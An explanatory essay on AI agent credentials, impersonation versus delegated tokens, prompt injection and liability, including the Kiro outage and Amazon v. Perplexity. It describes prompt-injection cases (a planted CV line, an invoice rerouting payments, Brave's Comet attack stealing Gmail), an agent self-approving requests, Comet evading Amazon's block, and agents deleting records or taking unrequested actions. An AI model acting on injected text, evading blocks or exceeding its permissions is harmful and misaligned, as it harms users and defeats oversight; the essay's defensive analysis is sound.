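The table's comparison is arguably unfair to impersonation because it gives the impersonation token too broad a scope. If the authorization server offered separate permissions for correcting and deleting suppliers, Alice could give the agent an impersonation token that allowed only corrections. The ledger would then refuse the deletion without receiving any information that an agent was involved. The authorization server could also determine the agent's rights itself and leave deletion out of every token it issued to that agent.

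This is correct, and it is often the better solution for a fixed ban. It works with older services and leaves the agent with no permission to misuse.

A narrow scope is less useful when the owner wants different rules for agents and employees. For example, agents might need approval to delete suppliers, while employees may delete them directly. An impersonation token that leaves out deletion blocks the agent even when it has approval, while one that includes deletion lets the agent delete without approval. The ledger could require approval for every deletion in Alice's name, but then she would also have to approve the deletions she makes herself.

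The authorization server could get round this by creating a permission called `suppliers.delete_with_approval` and giving it only to agents. The ledger could then distinguish the agent from Alice by its scope. The rule therefore still needs some visible sign of the actor, though it doesn't have to be an `act` claim.

AWS marks requests that come from its managed tool servers, so a policy can treat them differently from requests the user makes directly. In AWS's sample policy, one rule lets a user read stored files, and a second, named "DenyDeleteWhenAccessedViaMCP", blocks deletions that carry the mark. The user can still be allowed to delete files herself. But the tool server uses her credentials, so an agent that can also run commands on her computer might bypass the rule by calling AWS directly.

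Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a broader ban on any tool that its provider has not marked as read-only. An administrator can also block tool calls from a particular OAuth client. Google supports the client's identifier only in rules that deny access, which suits an intersection of permissions, where the agent's identity should only remove rights. But Google checks these attributes only for tool calls, so, as with AWS, a company using these rules also has to close any direct route to the same data.

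The ledger could hold the agent's deletion request for approval, show Alice the names of the 38 suppliers on its own page, and delete exactly those if she agreed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scheme that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation in this way. This should prevent an agent from getting approval for one deletion and carrying out another. The agent must also be unable to approve the request itself. If it works in Alice's own session, it can presumably press the approval button, and the ledger would record that as her consent.

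The ledger also shouldn't request approval too often. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. If Alice had to approve each of the agent's 1,200 calls, she would soon stop reading the requests and approve the deletion along with the rest. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine work and approval for rare or sensitive actions. Under that arrangement, Alice would have received one request in ten minutes.

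Even with good rules about actors, an agent's permissions can allow more than its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant, how many calls the agent may make, or that permission should end with the task. Alice's instruction to "tidy" depended on all four.

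South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn an instruction into exact rules about which records the agent may read or change. The user then corrects and approves the rules. Alice might or might not have noticed the word "delete" in those rules. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work, but they would still base security on the exact rules, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the agent.

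### Confused deputies and prompt injection

People tricked programs into misusing their authority long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The company had given a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. That directory also held the billing records. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user apparently had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

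Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had permission from the company to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which permission it was using. His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

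An agent with a service account can be confused in the same way. Suppose the finance department shares an agent whose account may delete suppliers, and a temporary worker without that permission asks it to delete one. The ledger checks the agent's account, finds the permission and deletes the record. A composite token would prevent this if the ledger allowed only actions that both the agent and the worker were permitted to take.

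DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy*, a software vendor's blog post, presents a preserved record of the user and actors as the way to avoid confused deputies. That would have worked for the temporary worker, but so would impersonation, because an agent that presents the worker's own token has only the worker's rights. Both address the cause of the confusion, which was that the user had been left out.

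Neither arrangement deals with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. He explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and that nothing inside the model firmly separates the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's words.

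David C's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that it never treats the name as a command. No equivalent exists for language models, and he thinks there may never be one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused. He favours safeguards outside the model and warns against filters that look for suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly.

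He also passes on a rule from a discussion between two programmers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this strict rule, once the invoice agent has read a supplier's invoice, it should have no more power over the ledger than the supplier has, which is presumably none. The company could divide the work so that the model reading invoices has no credential and can only fill in a form with an address and an amount. Ordinary software would check the form before anything reached the ledger. This would make the agent safer but much less flexible, and flexibility is a large part of the reason for using an agent.

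A composite token cannot enforce the rule, because it does not identify who wrote the text the agent has read. Suppose an invoice contains a planted instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's. Alice is allowed to change bank details, the scope covers the change, and the agent has the right to make it because its job includes correcting supplier records. The change takes one call, well within any quota. The token correctly identifies Alice and the invoice agent, every check passes, and the next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker.

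## Who answers for a harmful action

When every check passes and the harm happens anyway, someone has to deal with the loss. Suppose the finance department spends a week restoring the 38 deleted suppliers, and one of them charges a penalty because its payment arrived late. Alice's manager wants to know who is responsible, which could mean three different things:

- Who performed the act? Some person or program sent the deletion request, and something prompted it.
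- Who must explain it? Someone has to find out what happened, report it and fix whatever allowed it. This is accountability.
- Who is liable? The law or a contract may require someone to pay for the loss.

One party may perform a harmful action, another may have to explain it, and a third may have to pay for it. The agent may have sent the request, while Alice's employer has to explain the missing records to its auditors and the agent's developer has to pay for restoring them. The agent can only be the party that performed the act. It owns nothing, so it can't pay, and any explanation it gives is more text from the model whose choice is in doubt.

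### The usual argument against impersonation

Engineers often argue that agents need their own identities so that people can hold someone responsible for what they do. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn of an "accountability vacuum" when agents make valuable transactions without an identity that others can verify. The threats they list include an owner disclaiming an agent's actions. Their remedy includes cryptographically linking each agent's actions to a person, which they say creates "non-repudiable liability". South and colleagues also expect authenticated delegation to make chains of accountability clearer, because a service could check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for and what that user permitted.

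As an objection to impersonation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assign responsibility fairly, people have to know who acted.
2. Impersonation records only the user.
3. So the user gets the blame by default, whoever acted.

Some kinds of responsibility depend on knowing who acted. Alice's employer should not discipline her for deleting suppliers unless it has good reason to think she did it or carelessly let it happen. But a company can be liable without anyone knowing which of its employees made a mistake. If a delivery firm's van blocks a gate all day, the gate's owner can reasonably ask the firm to pay before it knows who parked there. The contract for the ledger may likewise make Alice's employer answerable for everything done through its accounts.

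When an agent impersonates a user, the ledger's log records only the user, but the authorization server's records or the agent's own log may still identify the agent. The user is most likely to be the only one recorded when Alice shares her session with an agent on her own laptop.

Whether the user is blamed by default depends on who assigns the blame. Colleagues who open the log and see Alice's name 1,206 times will probably blame Alice, and she will have to persuade them otherwise. A court would treat the log as evidence that the other side could challenge. However, the law may hold Alice or her employer liable even if everyone agrees that the agent acted. That liability would not result from the agent's name being missing from the log, so a composite token would not move it to anyone else.

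Impersonation still makes it harder and more expensive to prove who acted, and the user is often the person who most needs that proof.

### Electronic agents in American contract law

The main American rules on this subject are older than language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate actions or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each one. Alice's invoice agent fits that definition.

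Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this with any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure worked well. Under the drafters' official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. In the comment's examples, a purchase order is the buyer's whether she types her name on it and emails it, an authorized employee types her name for her, or a computer she has programmed sends the order when stock runs low.

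The comment explains that the rule keeps people from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person "operating or programing the machine". Alice operates the invoice agent, but its developer programmed it. The drafters probably had in mind one business that did both, as in their stock-ordering example, so the phrase does little to help choose between Alice's employer and the developer.

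Under Section 14, in the version at Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract for the parties "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms. The drafters held that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If the invoice agent ordered a year's supply of paper from a supplier's website, Alice's employer could not get out of the contract just by showing that no employee had seen the order.

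Neither section depends on whose name is in the token. If the employer admits that the agent was its tool, the order is the employer's under both impersonation and delegation. If the employer denies that, the name matters as evidence. The drafters expected security procedures to be useful when a business claims that a hacker sent an order, and an authenticated agent name in a signed token could help in the same way.

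The Act covers business, commercial and government dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and its drafters left out one-sided acts. Deleting suppliers from the employer's own records, as in Alice's case, is probably a one-sided act, so the Act would apply only by analogy. Even where the Act applies directly, attributing a record to someone does not settle the record's legal effect, which depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law.

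Section 10 gives some protection against mistakes, but less to people who use agents than to people who deal with them. If Alice mistyped an order on a supplier's automated website, and the site gave her no chance to correct it, she could undo the order by acting promptly, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. She would not have this protection if her own agent got the quantity wrong. The drafters call that a system error and leave most such errors to the ordinary law of mistake. But if two businesses had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one followed it, that business can escape an erroneous order that the other would have caught by following it too.

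The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but they foresaw programs that might learn from experience and act autonomously. They left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A court could therefore decide that a language model that chooses its own next step needs different treatment from a program that reorders stock.

### Actual and apparent authority

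Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers another way to decide whether an action binds the person behind it. A principal, such as an employer, is generally bound by what an agent does with either actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the principal told the agent and how the agent could reasonably understand it. Apparent authority depends on what the principal led an outsider to believe.

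Suppose an employer tells its purchasing manager never to spend more than $1,000 without asking. She orders $5,000 of paper from a supplier who knows nothing about the limit. She had no actual authority for the order, but the employer put her in a job that normally includes such orders, so the supplier could reasonably believe she had it. The employer has to pay the supplier and can take the matter up with her afterwards.

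Alice's instruction to tidy the records resembles actual authority, and the scope in the token resembles apparent authority. The ledger received the token but not the instruction. The token was valid, included `suppliers.write`, and came from an authorization server her employer had chosen to rely on. Even if "tidy" did not include deletion, the ledger's owner has a good argument that the employer made the deletion look authorized.

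With an impersonation token, the request appears to come from Alice, so the ledger has no agent's authority to check. Her employer could hardly object to that if she had given the agent her session. A composite token could slightly weaken the legal position of the ledger's owner. If the owner could see that an agent was making the request, and knew that agents sometimes delete records by mistake, a court might expect the owner to take more care over a large deletion.

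Agency law fits software imperfectly because a program is not a legal person and has no beliefs that could be reasonable or unreasonable. A court that treats the invoice agent as a tool may hold its user responsible for more than agency law would, since a tool, unlike a human agent, cannot exceed its authority. The comparison is still useful when an agent stops doing the user's work. If the developer had built the invoice agent to copy supplier prices for the developer's own use, the agent would be working for the developer in Alice's session, and Alice's permission for the clean-up should not cover the copying.

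### Recent law on AI agents

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provision comes from *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Liability under the law is not automatic, because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The bill's official digest describes the existing rule that people answer for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and a claimant relying on that rule would still have to prove carelessness. The law applies the same way whether the agent used Alice's token or its own.

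Courts have said less about liability for harm than about access. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping agent that the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers under an anti-hacking statute. The court described the agent as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other claims, such as those for careless damage.

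A website's terms can also place responsibility on the user. When Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse in September 2026, it told shoppers that using an unauthorized agent broke conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions are an agreement with the shopper, not with Meta, although Amazon's complaints were about Meta's conduct. If the ledger's terms banned outside agents, Alice's employer might likewise be the one that had broken them.

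Developers use contracts for the same purpose. *AI Agents Can Move Money* cites the terms of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company whose toolkit lets agents hold and spend money. Under those terms, an agent's actions through the software "are not acts of Coinbase". Such a clause may decide whether Coinbase or its customer pays, but it would not necessarily bind a third party the agent harmed.

### Four explanations for the missing suppliers

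The same deletion could have happened for different reasons. The table assumes that Alice was using the agent for work and that her employer had contracts with both the agent's developer and the ledger service. Those contracts, and the law where the parties are located, could change any of the answers.

| What happened | Alice | Her employer | The agent's developer | The ledger service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
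| Alice asked for the deletion | Answers for the decision | Bears the loss | Has little to answer for | Has little to answer for |
| The agent misread "tidy" | Explains her instruction and the access she gave | Bears the loss first and may claim against the developer | Explains the error and may be liable if it was careless | Liable only if it broke a promise or a duty of care |
| Planted text caused it | Probably blameless unless she ignored a warning | Bears the loss first and explains the agent's access | Explains its safeguards and may be liable if they were inadequate | Same as for a misreading |
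| Alice did it and blames the agent | Answers for the deletion and for lying | Bears the loss and needs proof against her | Has nothing to answer for if the records clear the agent | May have to provide its log |

The employer bears the loss first in every row because the records are its own. It can then try to recover the cost from someone else. If a supplier also lost money, the supplier would probably claim against the employer, since employers are usually liable for what their staff do carelessly in the course of their work.

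If Alice asked for the deletion, a composite log entry could lead a hurried reader to blame the software for her decision, because it names the invoice agent as the actor. The agent did send the request, but Alice's typed instruction is the important evidence. If she was allowed to delete suppliers and had good reason to, nobody may be at fault, even if the company later regrets the deletion.

When the agent has misread Alice, a useful test is whether a competent clerk told to tidy the supplier records would have deleted those 38. If so, Alice's instruction was the problem. If the clerk would have asked first, the employer has a better case against the developer, especially if the developer knew about similar errors and had not added a confirmation step. In California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the model made the choice on its own, but it could still argue that the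 employer gave the agent unnecessary permission to delete suppliers. A lawyer interviewed in *AI Agents Can Move Money* expects liability usually to "follow control", and the article suggests that users who remove approval steps or grant broad permissions may take on more legal risk.

If text that someone planted in an invoice caused the deletion, the agent had no actual authority for it, because Alice never wanted it. The person who planted the text could not rely on apparent authority either, since he knew that she had not agreed. He is the obvious person to hold liable, if he can be found. Among the other parties, responsibility depends on who should have prevented the deletion. Prompt injection is well known, so a developer would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable. So would an employer that let an agent read outsiders' invoices while it had permission to delete suppliers.

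So far, the choice of token has made little difference to who should pay. It matters most if Alice deleted the suppliers herself and blames the agent, because who should pay then depends almost entirely on who sent the request. If she and the agent shared a session, the ledger's log cannot disprove her claim. If the agent had its own composite token and no access to her session, an entry without an `act` claim would be strong evidence that she did it. The same logging would protect Alice if her employer wrongly accused her.

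But a dishonest Alice might be able to frame the agent. If it runs on her laptop, she could copy its bearer token and send the deletion request under the agent's name. Binding the token to a secret key would help only if she could not use that key too.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

A dispute at Amazon shows that people can know which program was involved and still disagree about who was at fault. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times later reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the report also covered a second outage and named another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

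According to employees cited in the Financial Times article reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Having the same permissions does not necessarily mean sharing a credential, since Kiro could have used the engineer's own or a separate one with equal rights.

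Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It wrote that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as adding that users configure what Kiro may do and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

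One of the Financial Times's sources disagreed, saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo objected to Amazon's claim that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It conceded that a person could have made the same error, but said that an AI agent had made this one.

These accounts can be reconciled. The agent may have chosen a bad action, the engineer may have had too much access, and the company may have been unwise to let the agent inherit that access without a second approval. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which fits this reading. If one engineer's mistake had been the only problem, correcting that engineer's permissions might have been enough.

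Amazon employed the engineers, developed the agent and ran the service, so it was answerable to its customers whichever explanation was right. If an outside company had used Kiro and broken its own systems, calling the cause "user error" would have moved the blame from Amazon to the customer, which is a good reason to be cautious about a seller's account of what its agent did.

This dispute was about who should have limited or supervised the agent. A clearer name in the log would not have resolved it, because nobody seriously argued that the engineer had made the change by hand.

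### What a composite token proves

If the ledger receives a valid composite token with the deletion request, the ledger's owner can show that the authorization server allowed the invoice agent to act for Alice, within a stated scope and until a stated time, and that the request used this permission. If the server properly authenticated the agent and nobody else could use the token, this proves that the agent acted under this grant. The agent's owner then cannot credibly deny any connection with it, and investigators can identify which developer to ask for records.

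Naming the agent does not prove that Alice wanted the deletion. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, explains that online merchants have usually treated a logged-in user's click on "buy" as authorized because the person, the account and the action were so closely linked. That link is weaker when an agent acts on a broad instruction, even if the agent is named.

Fortune (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and then finds a charge for it. The retailer can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider can show that she told the agent not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she gave the agent. A composite token would add the agent's name to the retailer's record, but the retailer still would not know about her instruction.

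The same is true of the ledger and the word "tidy". If Alice approved the 38 names on the ledger's own page, that would be better evidence of what she wanted, provided the agent could not have given that approval itself.

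## Why early agents act as the user, and the case for it

Many agents give the service no evidence of this kind, because they present only the user's credential. Usually the credential was already available, and using it required nobody else's cooperation. Some developers also defend this practice on principle. Perplexity, which makes a browser with a built-in agent, has had to defend the practice in court against Amazon.

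### Coding agents and the credentials already on the machine

A programmer's computer usually holds several working credentials, such as a key for a code-hosting site, a signed-in session with a cloud service and database passwords in configuration files, and the programmer's commands use them automatically. A coding agent that runs commands on the same machine under the same account can use them too, because the operating system does not distinguish the agent's commands from the programmer's. The agent therefore impersonates the programmer unless somebody prevents it, often without anyone having decided that it should.

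*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and lists "any credentials reachable from the agent's execution context" among the resources that this research tries to protect. For example, a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, meant that a malicious repository could steal data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed that she trusted the repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

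A programmer can reduce this risk by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files and keys the task needs, but agent software does not always make this easy. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public misuse reports, covering 13 agent frameworks, which found that users usually had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and facing constant requests for approval. Anyone who chooses unrestricted access to avoid the interruptions also gives the agent every key stored in those files.

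### Browser agents and services with no other way in

Browser agents get the user's authority just as easily. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that a developer builds one by adding a control program to an ordinary browser and connecting the program to a language model, which usually runs on the model provider's servers. The program sends the page's contents to the model and carries out the clicks and typing the model selects.

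An agent looks more like the user to a website when it shares more of her ordinary browsing data, including her passwords, her cookies and the data that sites have stored on her computer. An agent that shares none of this looks like someone on a different computer, while a site has no reason to think that an agent sharing all of it is anyone but the user. To buy something through her account, an agent has to share at least her session.

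A shop could avoid this by offering a programming interface for agents. Amazon has an interface for its affiliate programme, but its terms forbid applications that imitate Amazon's shopping app. The blogger knows of no alternative storefront for buying from Amazon, so a developer who wants an agent to shop there has little choice but to use the customer's logged-in session.

Developers of tool servers have a similar reason to reuse a key the user already has, because they often have to write their own code for signing in to the service behind the server.

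### Standards that leave the agent's name out by default

OAuth makes it easy to omit the agent because its ordinary consent flow has a standard field for the application but none for an agent running inside it.

Token exchange can add the agent's name to the token, but Jones and colleagues made that optional, so a developer who does only what the standard requires can get a working token that names only the user. Adding the agent's name is extra work for the developer and whoever runs the authorization server, while most of the benefit goes to the service's owner and anyone who has to investigate later.

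Letting the agent act as the user also makes its access easy to set up. Alice's employer has already decided which suppliers, emails and folders she can see, and those decisions apply to the agent as soon as it uses her credential. If the agent has its own rights, somebody has to set them in every system and update them when employees change jobs.

This saving is largest for an agent that only looks things up. It should not show Alice a document she couldn't open herself, and using her credential prevents this. An agent that serves a whole team is much harder to set up. South gives the example of agents in shared chat channels and codebases, where each member may have different permissions, and says no popular protocol supports them.

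But delegation can provide the same saving. The ledger's owner could start by letting the invoice agent do whatever the user named in the token may do, and add restrictions later. Inherited rights explain why developers chose impersonation, but they don't justify leaving out the agent's name.

### How common impersonation is

The claim that impersonation dominates among early agents rests on expert judgement. South's whitepaper states that agents "often act indistinguishably from users". This is an informed opinion, since an OpenID Foundation community group and many independent reviewers contributed to the whitepaper. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, supported the work with the author's time. However, "often" is not a measurement, and it does not mean that impersonation is more common than delegation. The OpenID Foundation's reports of shared credentials at private equity firms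 and insurers are anecdotes from specialists, who may be more likely to hear about the worst cases.

Services would have trouble producing a better figure from their own records, because they would count an agent that looks exactly like a user as a user. A useful survey would have to ask the people who build and run agents which credentials the agents use, and treat different kinds of agents separately. Impersonation is probably most common among browser agents and coding agents that run on a user's computer, and less common among products such as Drift, which connect to a company's records as registered applications.

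### How Amazon and Perplexity came to disagree

Perplexity built its browser, Comet, on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Comet includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to an appeals court quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Comet stores log-in details on the user's computer and uses them to make purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

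Comet also sends Amazon the same user-agent string as Chrome, so it does not even identify itself as Comet. The Assistant's requests look to Amazon like those of a signed-in customer using Chrome.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gives the company's account of how the dispute began. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. This resembled a service account, because the orders did not come from the customers' own accounts. Kaba writes that the feature broke the terms of Amazon's Prime membership and could make it hard for customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop and, according to Kaba, to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

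By early August 2025, Amazon had found the Assistant shopping in customers' accounts. It asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Kaba writes that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon complained again in September.

In the letter of 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents in the store and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. Putting "Comet" in the user-agent string would not have met these demands, because people also shop by hand in Comet. Amazon would have known which browser a customer was using, but not whether the customer or the Assistant had clicked "buy". To identify its agents, Perplexity would have had to mark the Assistant's requests separately.

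Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person. Customer Experience Dive reports that Amazon asked for damages and a court order.

Amazon's complaint, as Educated Guesswork quotes it, alleges that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer shopping in the Amazon Store". Amazon claims a right to know and control who uses its private servers. It also argues that criminals could take over the agent and that the agent gives customers a worse shopping experience. Kaba gives a small example of the worse experience, which is that the Assistant does not offer to add a product to a pending delivery, though doing so could save time and packaging.

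Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that plainly defends impersonation: "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." According to the post, Comet's assistant visits a website "with your credentials, your permissions, and your rights", a description very close to the token exchange standard's definition of impersonation.

### What the courts have decided

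Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal district court in San Francisco found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's agent had broken the federal law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account on a site that prohibits agents, even with the user's permission. The court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) write that the order would have barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon.com.

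Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and three other organizations in supporting Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

The judges had trouble finding a suitable comparison. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker thought the 1986 law was "not really built" to deal with AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

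On 4 August 2026, the court overturned the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, and that the Assistant was a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and "whoever" means a person. The user's browser sent the requests, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Assistant only helped the user navigate. Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, but that case was different because a company had itself continued to access Facebook's computers after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop.

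The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. McCarthy explains that it applied a rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The court found that the other considerations favoured Perplexity too. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

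The decision gives only limited support to impersonation. It depended on whose browser sent the requests, so Perplexity would presumably have won even if Comet had identified the Assistant in every request. A footnote also preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's account, thinks the opinion gives courts reason to look closely at what an agent's maker does to help its users. The law could treat the maker as the party acting if that help goes past some undefined point.

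On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that server evidence contradicts. She describes Amazon as now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. If the disputed statement is about which computers contacted Amazon, it concerns a fact on which the August ruling depended.

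Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This decision means only that Amazon may try to prove these claims. No court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law, and the August ruling addressed what Amazon was likely to prove under the anti-hacking laws.

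The litigation may already be affecting how developers build agents. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that the August ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices instead of contacting websites directly. Such agents can usually use a session in which the user is already logged in. This design also makes it easy to hide the agent, although the ruling does not reward hiding it.

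### Should a user's tool have the user's rights?

Perplexity's main argument is that people are entitled to help. Customer Experience Dive quotes the company's complaint that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Educated Guesswork points out that executives routinely have assistants do their clerical work, and many more people could benefit from one that cost $100 a month.

The comparison with hired help favours delegation. An assistant who collects a parcel for her employer normally gives her own name and says whom she works for, so she can use the employer's authority without claiming to be the employer.

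Web browsers are a better comparison for Perplexity. Engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" because it is meant to serve its user, even when a site's owner would prefer otherwise. It may block advertisements, translate a page or pass the text to a screen reader. Educated Guesswork notes that the web's main standards body tells designers to put users' needs first when there is a conflict. Few people would say that a blind customer must tell a shop she uses a screen reader. If an agent is just another way of using the page, it is hard to see why she should have to disclose the agent either.

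But a screen reader leaves the decisions to the user, whereas the Assistant chooses what to click based on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Attackers can also influence those choices. Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a Reddit page and, when a user asked Comet to summarize it, take over her Perplexity account and steal email from her Gmail. An agent can also go too far without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study that found harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic prompting.

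Educated Guesswork doubts that such attacks explain Amazon's lawsuit. A serious flaw in an ordinary browser can do equal damage, and the post questions whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix such flaws. Identifying the agent would not prevent the attacks, but it would let Amazon ask customers to confirm an agent's purchases without adding a step to the purchases they make themselves. So the argument from users' rights is a good reason to let people use agents, but a weaker reason to make those agents indistinguishable from their users.

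It is weaker still at work. An Amazon customer is spending her own money, but Alice's access to the ledger belongs to her employer, which can decide that her right to delete suppliers does not extend to software she has chosen.

### Old services and unwilling ones

Impersonation also lets people use agents on services that don't explicitly support them. Someone who depends on a supplier's ten-year-old ordering site could wait a long time for it to support composite tokens, but she can start using a browser agent there today.

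This is a strong argument for borrowing the user's session, but not for concealing that an agent is using it. A browser agent could send its own signed name along with the customer's cookie, and an old site would probably ignore the name. Inside a company, gateways and separate keys for each agent also restore some of the ability to audit agents and revoke their access that is lost through impersonation.

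An agent's maker faces more risk when a service can identify the agent, because the service can then easily block it. Amazon has a commercial reason to do so. Many of its search results are advertisements that sellers pay to place near the top, and an agent can skip them. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

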